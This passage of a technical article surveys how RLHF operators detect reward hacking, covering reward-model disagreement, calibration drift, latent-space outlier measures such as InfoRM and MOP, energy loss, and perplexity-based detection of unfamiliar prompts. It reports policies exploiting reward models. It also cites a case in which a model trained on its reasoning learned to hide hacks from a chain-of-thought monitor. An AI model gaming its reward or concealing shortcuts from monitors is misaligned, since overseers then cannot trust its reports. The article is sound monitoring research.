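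A growing upper tail is a good reason to read the highest-scoring answers. A tail that isn't growing is only weak evidence against exploitation, especially when the reward has a maximum. For example, a policy can exploit a score between 0 and 1 even though such a score can't have a heavy tail.

### When reward models disagree

Averaging several reward models makes it harder for a policy to profit from one model's mistakes, an approach that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) helped to establish. The separate scores also give a monitor something to measure. With $J$ models on a common scale and $\bar r$ as their average score, Afrin and Shihab define disagreement about an answer as

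$$D = \frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j-\bar r)^2 .$$

Suppose three reward models score an unusual but good answer 0, 1 and 2, and a confident but false answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.67 for the good answer and 0.007 for the false one. A monitor that flagged high disagreement would flag the good answer and pass the false one.

More models of the same kind don't solve this. If their errors have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, the $J$ models are equivalent to only $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5.

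Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal an error shared by all the reward models. If every model overrates confident answers by 2 points, the scores are exactly what they would be if confident answers really were 2 points better. Rising disagreement is a useful warning that the policy is producing answers the reward models can't score reliably, but low disagreement is reassuring only if there is some reason, apart from the scores, to believe that the models make different mistakes.

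### What happens to the reward model's accuracy

In an early measurement, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a small reward model trained on English summaries and translated its test data into French, Spanish and German (*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*). Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

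| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar answers harmed the reward model's performance much more than unfamiliar prompts did, which is a problem for RLHF because training changes the answers. When a few random words were replaced, inserted or deleted, accuracy fell faster than confidence. Heavier changes lowered confidence too, and calibration became better than on the original text. Moderate drift may therefore be more dangerous, because the reward model becomes less accurate while its confidence stays almost as high.

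LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar text using $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward-model scores of the two answers in a pair. The AUROC was 0.73 for translated answers and 0.63 for translated prompts. This detector flags text as unfamiliar when the scores are low. A policy that exploits the reward model produces answers with high scores, so the detector would rate them as especially familiar.

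In 2023, Meta addressed this problem by continuing to collect preferences. Annotators supplied new comparisons every week, and before each new round of tuning, the team gathered comparisons of answers from its latest models. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in total, and held out 1,000 from each batch to test the reward model's accuracy on new data.

A reward model's accuracy depends on how close the two answers are in quality. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 80.7% of the time when they called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. If a better policy produces pairs that are closer in quality, accuracy will drop even though the reward model hasn't become worse at judging any given pair. Comparing accuracy within each category avoids this problem.

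Ackermann and colleagues used the cheaper method of reweighting old comparisons. In a two-dimensional toy problem, where they could measure the effects directly, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current choices dropped quickly, and the true reward improved and then worsened. Retraining the reward model on the reweighted comparisons restored enough accuracy for the policy to keep improving.

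The weights' contribution is less clear in language models. To weight a comparison, the method divides the probability of its two answers under the new policy by their probability under the old one, then raises the result to a power $\eta$. With $\eta=0.001$, which Ackermann's team used to keep the weights stable, a pair that has become 1,000 times as likely gets a weight of at most 1.007. The method also worked with labels from GPT-4.1 nano, where the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%, but such mild reweighting can hardly explain the whole increase.

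### A run in which reward and truth stayed together

Overoptimization isn't inevitable. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 of its training answers against the answer key. The key didn't affect the reward, which came from a 27-billion-parameter judge built by their company. The judge estimated the probability that the final answer was correct. They had calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then frozen it.

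The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. When a second judge used the same base model's ordinary next-token probabilities, its average reward stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below. The calibration error was 0.074 for the first judge and 0.141 for the second. Accuracy on a held-out test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly matching the 76.9% from training on the answer key.

Average answer length also rose, from 837 to 1,056 tokens. A length alarm would have flagged this increase, as it would have in the PPO run of *Secrets of RLHF*, where longer answers accompanied a misleading reward. But training on the answer key also lengthened answers, to 1,049 tokens, so here the extra length came with learning to solve the problems.

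The judge did less well on 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed. It gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred hard examples. Their evidence covers one random seed, one small policy and only mathematics, where "correct" has a clear meaning. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, whereas most of Gao's proxies were smaller than their policies.

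One hundred steps may also be too few. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap AI judge that checked answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they graded answers to separate test questions with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Both runs would still have looked healthy at step 100.

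### Checking the scores against an outside judgement

Yang's team drew conclusions from the direction of the two judges' curves, not the size of the gap between them, because a strict judge always gives lower marks than a lenient one. A constant bias moves a curve up or down, but it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors could still change as the policy's style changes, so the team also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as satisfied.

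Another approach is to track the correlation between reward and true quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) did this while training a model on legal reasoning, and the correlation stayed near zero. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. KL was still below 0.01 nats, so a KL alarm would almost certainly not have gone off. After training, accuracy on a pool of 320 questions was 43 points lower than at the start.

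*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends watching this correlation on a fixed reference distribution. The prompts should stay fixed, but the answers have to be new, because the correlation can't change if the answers are stored and the reward model is frozen. The correlation can also fall harmlessly if nearly all answers become good, because there is then little variation left to predict.

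For ordinary RLHF, a blind comparison between old and new answers is easier to interpret. The operator generates one answer to each of, say, 400 fixed prompts with the baseline policy and another with the current policy. People choose between them without knowing which is which. The reward model makes its own prediction of the result, the average of

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{now}})-r(x,y_{\text{base}})\big).$$

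The arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels out. If the score has risen by 1 on every prompt, the predicted win rate is 73%. With 400 judgements, the measured rate has a margin of error of about 5 points. A measured rate of 70% would support the rise in score, 52% would give no clear evidence of improvement, and 40% would mean the policy had become worse while its score went up. An overconfident reward model will predict too high a rate even when training is going well, so the operator should make the same comparison early in training and see whether the gap grows.

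For questions with checkable answers, an answer key is better than human judgement, because people may prefer a long, plausible answer that is wrong. If human judgements cost too much, the operator can use a stronger judge from another model family instead, preferably alongside an exact checker on some of the prompts, because the two are unlikely to make the same errors. The operator has to keep the chosen check out of the training reward, because a policy optimized against it could learn to exploit it too.

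## Can the reward model's internal state show what its score hides?

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a long list of numbers, called a representation, into a single score. The representation holds far more information about an answer than the score does, so two answers with the same score can have very different representations. When a policy has learned to exploit the reward model, its answers may score as well as good ones but have representations far from those of normal answers. Human comparisons and answer keys are expensive, but the reward model already computes a representation for every answer it scores.

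### A reward model with a bottleneck

An ordinary representation contains plenty of information that has nothing to do with quality, and an answer can be unusual in harmless ways. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to remove the irrelevant part. Their reward model has an encoder that turns each prompt and answer $x$ into a normal distribution over points $s$. The model draws a point from that distribution, and a small network $g$ converts the point into a score. For a preferred answer $x_w$ and a rejected answer $x_l$, training maximizes

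$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big) - \lambda\sum_{x\in\{x_w,x_l\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x)\,\|\,\psi(s)\big),$$

where $\psi$ is a fixed normal distribution centred on zero and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The second penalizes the encoder for every detail it passes on. If $\psi$ has a standard deviation of 1, the penalty for a coordinate with mean $m$ and standard deviation $v$ is $\frac12(m^2+v^2-1-\ln v^2)$ nats. A coordinate that doesn't depend on the answer can have $m=0$ and $v=1$, which makes its penalty zero. A coordinate that places an answer at $m=2$ with $v=0.5$ has a penalty of 2.3 nats, so the encoder keeps such a feature only if it improves preference prediction enough to offset that.

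Overoptimized policies produced many outliers in this compressed space, which the team didn't see in reward models without the bottleneck. The 2024 paper summarized the outliers with a Cluster Separation Index, which measures how far the policy's answers deviate from the reference model's. It reports that the index tracked overoptimization across a broad range of datasets and could guide early stopping. But the index has no obvious healthy value, so an operator would have to learn from experience which readings are normal.

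### From distance to p-value

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, proposed a measure that does have an expected value, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). The procedure has four steps:

1. Run answers from the reference model and the current policy through InfoRM, and store their representations.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the reference model's representations. For each of the policy's answers, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$.
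3. Convert each distance to a p-value. If the reference representations follow a normal distribution with $K$ coordinates, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom, and the p-value is the probability of a value at least that large.
4. Report the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01.

Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations between features. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, length and detail, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation among the reference answers is 0.9, because longer answers usually contain more detail. The reward model uses only length. Answer A lies at (2, 2) and answer B at (2, −2), so both score 2, and both are 2.83 units from the centre by ordinary distance. But $d^2$ is 4.2 for A and 80 for B. With two coordinates the p-value is $e^{-d^2/2}$, which gives 0.12 for A and about $4\times10^{-18}$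 for B. B is a long answer with very little detail, which the reference model almost never writes.

If the policy hasn't changed, the p-values of its answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 1% of them fall below 0.01 by chance. A sample of 1,000 answers would then contain about 10 outliers, and anything from 4 to 17 would be unremarkable.

The 1% figure depends on having enough reference answers to estimate $\Sigma$. With 64 coordinates and 500 reference answers, about 9% of new answers from an unchanged model would fall below 0.01, compared with about 1.3% with 5,000 reference answers. Miao and colleagues also apply a filter that keeps only samples within a high-probability region, to bring the data closer to a normal distribution. Discarding extreme reference answers shrinks the estimated spread, which would also push this share above 1%. An operator can measure the actual share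 by running a separate sample of reference answers through the same procedure.

MOP is much better at detecting a few extreme answers than a small change in all of them. If every answer moved by one standard deviation along one of 64 coordinates, MOP would rise only from 1% to about 1.3%, even though the mean of that coordinate over 1,000 answers would move by more than 30 standard errors. A two-sample test such as MMD, run on the same representations, would detect such a shift.

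### Tests on four language models

Miao and colleagues trained policies from Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then ran PPO on prompts from the same data. Their main analysis used three sets of prompts, and they repeated it on fifteen datasets for each model.

In every case, hacked answers lay far from the reference model's answers, while the policy's normal answers stayed among them. MOP was low early in training and rose sharply as outliers appeared. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate against the supervised model, as judged by GPT-4, also fell markedly late in training. The choice of distance measure mattered. In a comparison of three measures on one model and dataset, Euclidean distance did not separate hacked from normal answers, and cosine distance was close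 to zero for nearly all answers.

GPT-4 also decided which answers counted as hacked. The team gave it a list of known symptoms, including excessive caution, missing the point of the question, and verbose or repetitive text. In a related paper, the group found more than 95% agreement between such labels and human judgements, so the labels are probably good for familiar kinds of hacking. An exploit outside the list would have counted as a normal answer, so the experiments can't show whether MOP would catch a new one.

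In the same paper, repeating the analysis with an ordinary reward model's representations produced more scattered points, and outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. Adding a Mahalanobis calculation to an existing reward model is therefore unlikely to work.

An operator can still keep the existing reward model for training and use InfoRM only as a monitor. The experiments support this, since the team used InfoRM's space to examine policies trained against other reward models. The bottleneck doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. With Llama2-7B as the base, InfoRM correctly predicted 73.7% of held-out helpfulness comparisons, compared with 73.6% for the ordinary model. On RewardBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar comparisons, InfoRM scored 68.7% and the ordinary model 64.9%.

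A policy may also leave the reference distribution because it has learned something useful. If the reference model never cites a source and the new policy always does, correctly, those answers could be outliers too. The normal answers in these experiments stayed close to the reference, but the policies were small models trained on ordinary dialogue. An operator can use a high MOP to decide which answers to read, but someone still has to judge them.

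### Signals inside the policy

Another signal comes from the language model being trained and needs no special reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measured what happens to the policy's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They define the energy loss of a layer as

$$\Delta E = \|h^{\mathrm{in}}\|_1 - \|h^{\mathrm{out}}\|_1 ,$$

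where $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the list. If the final layer receives $(3,-2,1)$ and returns $(2,-1,1)$, the energy loss is $6-4=2$. For a whole answer, they average this over all tokens.

Final-layer energy loss rose gradually during PPO in the tested models, which included Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. It rose more in answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked than in normal ones. Earlier layers showed less consistent patterns. Unlike MOP, energy loss has no expected value for a healthy policy, and some increase is normal during training, so a threshold would have to come from earlier runs of the same kind.

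The paper's theoretical explanation is that high energy loss limits how much an answer can depend on its prompt, but the argument for this is weaker than the experiments. The bound on this dependence uses the difference between each prompt's energy loss and a constant, which by the paper's definition is the average energy loss. The bound therefore depends on how much energy loss varies between prompts, so a uniform rise would leave it unchanged. A second theorem bounds the dependence by the size of the final layer's output. This fits the evidence better because most of the observed rise in energy loss came from a shrinking output.

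To test the link directly, the team compared the perplexity of each answer with and without its context. If an answer has a perplexity of 5 with the question and 20 without it, the question evidently shaped the answer. A stock warning to consult a professional might have a perplexity of 4 with the question and 5 without it. Answers with excessive energy loss tended to depend less on their context. This perplexity gap is a useful drift signal by itself, and it needs only token probabilities, whereas energy loss needs access to hidden states.

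*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* uses the policy's hidden states to correct the reward model rather than to trigger an alarm. The method, R2M, is based on the observation that answers with similar deep-layer hidden states tend to receive similar scores. A small added module mixes the policy's final-layer states into the reward model's representation before scoring. After each policy update, R2M retrains only that module and the scoring layer. Adding R2M to the reinforcement learning algorithm raised the win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, and by 6.3% on summarization.

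R2M needs no new human labels because it treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. This is also its weak point. If the reward model already overrates apologies, an apology may well score highest, and the update will then reinforce the mistake. An operator using R2M would also need to keep a frozen reward model so that scores from different steps stay comparable.

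### A score with several dimensions

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), the reward model compares answers on three learned dimensions, which roughly correspond to helpfulness versus verbosity, factual accuracy versus fluency, and safety versus directness. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model calculates by how much each one beats the others on every dimension.

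The drift measure uses the share of the variance that falls on each dimension. If $\alpha_l(t)$ is the share for dimension $l$ at step $t$, drift is the KL divergence from the initial shares:

$$\mathcal D(t) = \sum_l \alpha_l(t)\log\frac{\alpha_l(t)}{\alpha_l(0)} .$$

If each dimension starts with a third of the variance, a change to 40%, 30% and 30% gives a drift of only 0.01, while 80%, 10% and 10% gives 0.46. When drift exceeds a threshold, a controller lowers the weight of the dimension whose share has grown and raises the others. It also increases the ordinary KL penalty until the drift subsides. At the controller's strongest setting, the first update in the 80% case would change the weights from 1 each to about 0.18, 1.41 and 1.41.

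A Llama-3-8B model trained this way reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. A model trained using GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size reached 41.9% and gave longer answers. The comparison covers the whole method, including the way it calculates rewards from three dimensions, so it doesn't show how much the drift controller contributed.

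The formula also suggests how the controller could fail. It measures differences among answers to the same prompt, so it can detect padding while some answers are padded and others aren't. Once all eight are equally padded, the padding dimension's variance almost disappears. If its share fell to 2% and the others rose to 49% each, the drift would be 0.32, so the alarm might still go off. But the controller would treat padding as neglected and increase its weight. Comparing the policy's answers with stored answers from the reference model, as MOP does, avoids this problem.

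### When the measure becomes a penalty

A measure that detects hacking might also help prevent it. Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of each answer's Mahalanobis distance from its reward, which penalized unusual answers more. The table shows how GPT-4 judged the penalized Llama2-7B policy against two others, all trained with InfoRM.

| Opponent | Prompts | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
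| No penalty | Helpfulness | 28.2% | 47.6% | 24.2% |
| No penalty | Harmlessness | 39.2% | 44.5% | 16.3% |
| KL penalty | Helpfulness | 57.0% | 30.0% | 13.0% |
| KL penalty | Harmlessness | 30.0% | 45.8% | 24.2% |

The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still allowed some hacking. On helpfulness prompts it made little difference, but it did far less harm than the KL penalty. The other three models showed broadly the same pattern. The paper's explanation is that a KL penalty discourages any change in wording, while the distance penalty lets the policy write differently as long as InfoRM's internal representation of the response stays close to that of a normal answer.

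MOP also stayed low in the penalized runs, but this is weak evidence because the penalty and MOP use the same distance. Training pushed that distance down directly, so it would have fallen whether the policy stopped hacking or found exploits that looked normal. GPT-4's judgements are better evidence because they weren't part of the reward. They showed fewer hacked answers and no late collapse in the win rate.

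Miao and colleagues ran a check of this kind in their energy-loss experiments. They penalized changes in energy loss, then looked at the answers in InfoRM's space, which the penalty didn't use, and found that outliers had become much rarer. With Llama3-8B on a set of general instructions, the penalized policy beat plain PPO in 68% of comparisons and lost in 12%. Against PPO with a KL penalty, it won 51% and lost 20%.

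Google got a much worse result when the training reward also depended on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which describes the training run as small and not part of any production model.

During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. A monitor that counted those terms would have shown a large improvement. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused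 the decline.

Google's model could make its reasoning look better without changing its behaviour, because a model can leave a shortcut out of its reasoning and still take it. InfoRM instead calculates its distance measure from the answer itself, so the policy has to write a different answer to reduce the penalty. An answer that is both highly rewarded and close to normal is more likely to be good. That makes the favourable result plausible, but it doesn't rule out exploits that InfoRM scores as close to normal. A longer run or a stronger policy would have more opportunity to find them.

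One precaution would be to train two InfoRM models on separate halves of the preference data, using the first for the penalty and the second only for monitoring. If outliers became rarer in the first model's latent space but more common in the second's, the policy would probably be learning to avoid the penalty while still exploiting the reward model. Both models could still miss the same exploits, especially if the same annotators supplied both halves of the data.

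## Does perplexity reveal unfamiliar prompts?

After release, users can start asking for things that were not in the training data of either the policy or the reward model. A language model should give such prompts a low probability, because it learned its probabilities from its training data. An operator could therefore compute the perplexity of incoming prompts, without needing labels or answers, and treat a rising average as a warning. Researchers call the general problem out-of-distribution detection. Perplexity works very well for some kinds of new text but no better than guessing for others.

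### Which text, and under which model?

Prompt perplexity averages over the prompt's tokens, while answer perplexity averages over the answer's tokens, given the prompt, so one can be high when the other is low. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022), a model trained to summarize BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". The CNN articles were unfamiliar to the model, but a stock sentence like that can easily have low perplexity.

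Perplexity also depends on which model scores the prompt. A base model, trained only to predict text, gives a measure of how common the prompt is in general writing. The reference model has also been trained on the fine-tuning data, so its perplexity better indicates which prompts are unfamiliar to the policy. The policy is a poor choice because its probabilities change whenever its weights do. Whichever model the operator picks, it should score only the user's words. A long system prompt repeated in every request would dilute any change, and a base model may not have been trained on the markers that separate chat turns.

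### Evidence that perplexity tracks familiarity

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) made an early argument for prompt perplexity in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*. They asked OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, to sort news articles by topic. Four similar questions about the same articles gave accuracies from 40.9% to 71.2%. They then used paraphrasing to expand the set to 108 wordings and computed the perplexity of each wording together with the article, averaged over 1,000 articles. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, so the model tended to be more accurate with wordings that had lower perplexity.

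The link was weaker for other tasks and reversed for film reviews, where the model gave the correct label somewhat more probability when the wording had higher perplexity (a correlation of 0.35). All the wordings for a task asked for the same thing, so the experiment provides some evidence about unfamiliar phrasing but little about users who bring a new topic.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared perplexity directly with training data in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They used OLMo, a family of models whose training corpus is public, and tested it on simple true and false statements. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, odd word order, negation or translation, then counted how often each six-token sequence appeared in the corpus. Across a dozen versions of the dataset, average perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with the logarithm of the average count, so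 it accounted for about half the variation in log count between versions. These are averages over whole datasets, and the correlation for single prompts could be much weaker.

The same study tested whether high perplexity accompanies problems in the model's hidden states. It used truthfulness probes, which are small classifiers that predict from a hidden state whether a statement is true. On the original statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Their AUROC fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order raised the perplexity. Haller and colleagues trained new probes for each altered version, so the decline can't simply be due to testing probes on text unlike their training data.

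Translating prompts into French and Spanish hurt the probes more than the other changes did but didn't measurably raise perplexity, so a monitor based on prompt perplexity would have missed it. The relationship also varied widely between models. As perplexity rose, probe performance fell steeply in Llama 3.1 70B but barely in Gemma-3 4B. An alarm threshold set on one model is therefore a poor guide to when probe performance will start to drop on another.

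### Unfamiliar text with low perplexity

Ren and colleagues tested whether the perplexity of their BBC summarizer's output could distinguish CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles. The AUROC was 0.424, worse than guessing, because summaries of the CNN and Daily Mail articles tended to have *lower* perplexity. Reddit stories were much easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.909. For a translation model, the AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.66 across nine test sets. These results concern the perplexity of outputs, so they don't settle how well the perplexity of prompts works.

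In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) measured the perplexity of the input itself. They used Pythia-160M, a small model trained on a broad public text collection called the Pile, and tried to distinguish five other kinds of text from the Pile. The last column of the table gives the share of these other texts that would pass as familiar if the operator set the threshold to flag 5% of familiar texts.

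| New text | AUROC of perplexity | New texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 3% |
| Articles about long Covid | 0.895 | 69% |
| Clinical notes | 0.859 | 65% |
| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 73% |
| Company annual reports | 0.483 | 87% |
| Mean | 0.776 | 59% |

An alarm on individual prompts would miss more than two-thirds of the long Covid articles, even though their AUROC is near 0.9. These results come from a single model with 160 million parameters, and a larger one might rank the datasets differently. I doubt that a larger model's perplexity would reveal the annual reports, though, because formulaic business prose is easy for any model to predict.

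### Why new text can be predictable

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, so an unfamiliar prompt can have low perplexity if it repeats itself. Suppose a 40-token string of nonsense averages 8 nats per token the first time it appears. If a user pastes it ten times in a row, the model can predict the nine later copies from the first, at perhaps 0.1 nats per token. The average for the whole prompt falls to 0.89 nats and the perplexity to 2.4, far below that of ordinary prose. A familiar request can also have high perplexity if it contains something unpredictable, such as the digits of an order number.

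Length also distorts the comparison, especially if a monitor uses the probability of the whole text. A 10-token prompt at 5 nats per token has a log-probability of −50, and a 200-token prompt at 3 nats per token has one of −600, so the short prompt looks far more probable. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.008 for whole-text probability. The familiar texts were long newsgroup posts and the new ones were short extracts from film reviews, and the new texts almost always received higher probabilities than the familiar ones.

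Perplexity divides by the number of tokens, which removes most of the effect of length. Some remains because the first tokens of a text must be predicted from little context. If the first 10 tokens have an average loss of 6 nats and later ones 3, a 10-token prompt has a perplexity of 403 and a 200-token prompt has a perplexity of 23. The alarm would then go off if users just started writing shorter prompts. Comparing only prompts of similar length avoids this.

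Tokenization causes a subtler error. If a rare word is a single token with a probability of 1 in 1,000, its perplexity is 1,000. If the tokenizer splits the word into three pieces with a probability of 1 in 10 each, the word is just as improbable, but its perplexity is 10. Tokenizers built mainly for English tend to split other languages into more pieces, which may partly explain why translation didn't raise perplexity in the probe experiment. Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters instead of tokens makes the measure depend less on the tokenizer, although the amount of information per character also varies between languages.

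Perplexity is computed from an average over all tokens, so it can hide a short unusual passage. A 1,000-token document at 2 nats per token has a perplexity of 7.4. If 20 of its tokens are a strange instruction at 8 nats each, the perplexity rises only to 8.3, well within the normal variation between documents. The highest average over any 20 consecutive tokens is also worth logging, because in this example it would rise from around 2 nats to 8.

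### Comparing two models

A likelihood ratio corrects for text that is simply easy or hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues divide the probability of a text under a base model by its probability under a copy fine-tuned on familiar data:

$$S(x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}.$$

A high ratio means that fine-tuning raised the text's probability only slightly or lowered it, which suggests that the text is unlike the fine-tuning data.

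Suppose an assistant answers tax questions. A familiar prompt is "Can a sole trader carry back a terminal loss?" and an unfamiliar one is "Tell me a bedtime story about a sleepy bear." Assume each has ten tokens.

| | Tax question | Bedtime story |
|---|---|---|
| Nats per token, base model | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Nats per token, fine-tuned model | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Perplexity, fine-tuned model | 12.2 | 9.0 |
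| $\log S$ for the whole prompt | −15 | +2 |

The bedtime story has the lower perplexity under both models, so perplexity alone would rank it as the more familiar prompt. The ratio of the two models' probabilities gives the correct order, because fine-tuning made the tax question about 3 million times as probable and the story about 7 times less probable.

With Llama 2 7B, the ratio raised the AUROC on the newsgroup task from 0.008 to 1.000. It also helped on CLINC150, a set of short requests to a digital assistant, where the new texts were closer to the familiar ones. There, the AUROC for requests outside the known categories rose from 0.821 to 0.917.

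The ratio gave mixed results on spam. With a model fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, it detected spam in the Enron email collection with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.721 for plain likelihood. On text messages it did worse than plain likelihood, at 0.866 against 0.960. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. Both models give misspelled words a low probability, so dividing one probability by the other cancels the most useful clue. Fine-tuning the base model on known spam raised the AUROC to 1.000, but that requires examples of the spam the monitor is meant to detect.

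The ratio failed badly on short questions. For a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.21 for general reading-comprehension questions and 0.13 for yes-or-no questions. The paper attributes this to the questions being short and uninformative, but uninformative questions should give an AUROC near 0.5. At 0.13, the ratio usually ranked the maths problems as less familiar than the yes-or-no questions. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on answers does not prevent the probabilities of questions from falling. Each token would then add a little to $\log S$, so long maths problems would have the highest totals.

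Scoring the model's answer given the question raised these two figures to 0.74 and 0.75. For a model fine-tuned on law, the same method gave 0.39 and 0.13. Scoring the answer without its question was more reliable, giving 0.61 to 0.99 over six comparisons with the two models. It fell to 0.50 in one test of a larger maths model. The result of any method that uses answers depends on the policy as well as the prompts.

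To monitor prompts, it seems better to fine-tune a small model on the baseline prompts and compare it with its base model. The training loss then covers every prompt token, and the policy isn't involved. This also suits a general-purpose assistant, whose fine-tuning data may be too varied to define what is familiar.

### Measuring distance between representations

Another option is to use the model's hidden states instead of token probabilities. Ren and colleagues averaged the final-layer states over all the tokens of an input and measured the Mahalanobis distance from the average of 10,000 familiar inputs, much as InfoRM does for answers. This gave an AUROC of 0.651 for the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Subtracting the input's distance to a second average, fitted to general web text, raised the AUROC to 0.828. Like the likelihood ratio, the subtraction removes whatever makes a text unusual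 in general.

None of the detectors tested had an AUROC above 0.52 on a set of legal texts given to the translation model. These texts may not have been very unfamiliar, since they shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did. An AUROC of this kind measures how well a detector separates two datasets, and a model doesn't necessarily handle a new dataset badly.

Hofmann and colleagues argue that averaging over tokens discards too much information. In their toy example, each text has two tokens, and each token is represented by two numbers. Familiar texts contain tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfamiliar ones contain tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so comparing averages cannot separate them, whatever distance is used.

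Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

1. Learn a direction $w$ from familiar texts, and compute $w\cdot z$ for every token representation $z$.
2. Turn these values into weights with a softmax, so that tokens that match $w$ count more.
3. Take the weighted average of $w\cdot z$ within the text, and compare it with the same quantity over all familiar texts.
4. Square the difference, and add up the results for many learned directions.

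With $w=(1,1)$, the two tokens of a familiar text have values of 2 and −2. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.982, so the weighted average is 1.93, the same as for the familiar texts as a whole. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text have a value of 0, so its weighted average is 0 and its squared difference from the familiar average is about 3.7, compared with 0 for the familiar text.

On the five datasets in the table above, AP-OOD had a mean AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.776 for perplexity. Plain Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.678, so hidden states aren't always a better signal than probabilities. AP-OOD's advantage also shrinks at a strict threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed 56% of the new texts on average, against 59% for perplexity, and on 4chan posts it did worse than perplexity, missing 88% against 73%. AP-OOD did far better with a summarizer fine-tuned on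 BBC articles, where its AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.975. A chat assistant's training data are probably closer in breadth to the Pile than to BBC articles, so it is safer to expect the smaller improvement.

### Reinforcement learning changes prompt probabilities too

Reinforcement learning normally computes the loss on the policy's answers, not on the prompts. But the same weights determine the probabilities of both, so training on answers can change the probability the policy assigns to a prompt. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) call this change Query-KL in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*. They measure it by comparing the probability of each training prompt under the current policy with its probability before reinforcement learning.

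Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 8,500 mathematics problems using GRPO and the usual KL penalty on answers. The KL for answers ended at 0.060, while Query-KL reached 0.968. When Query-KL was penalized instead, it stayed at 0.004 and the KL for answers was 0.100. Average accuracy on a set of 500 problems, at sampling temperatures up to 1, was 80.9%, compared with 68.8% under the usual penalty.

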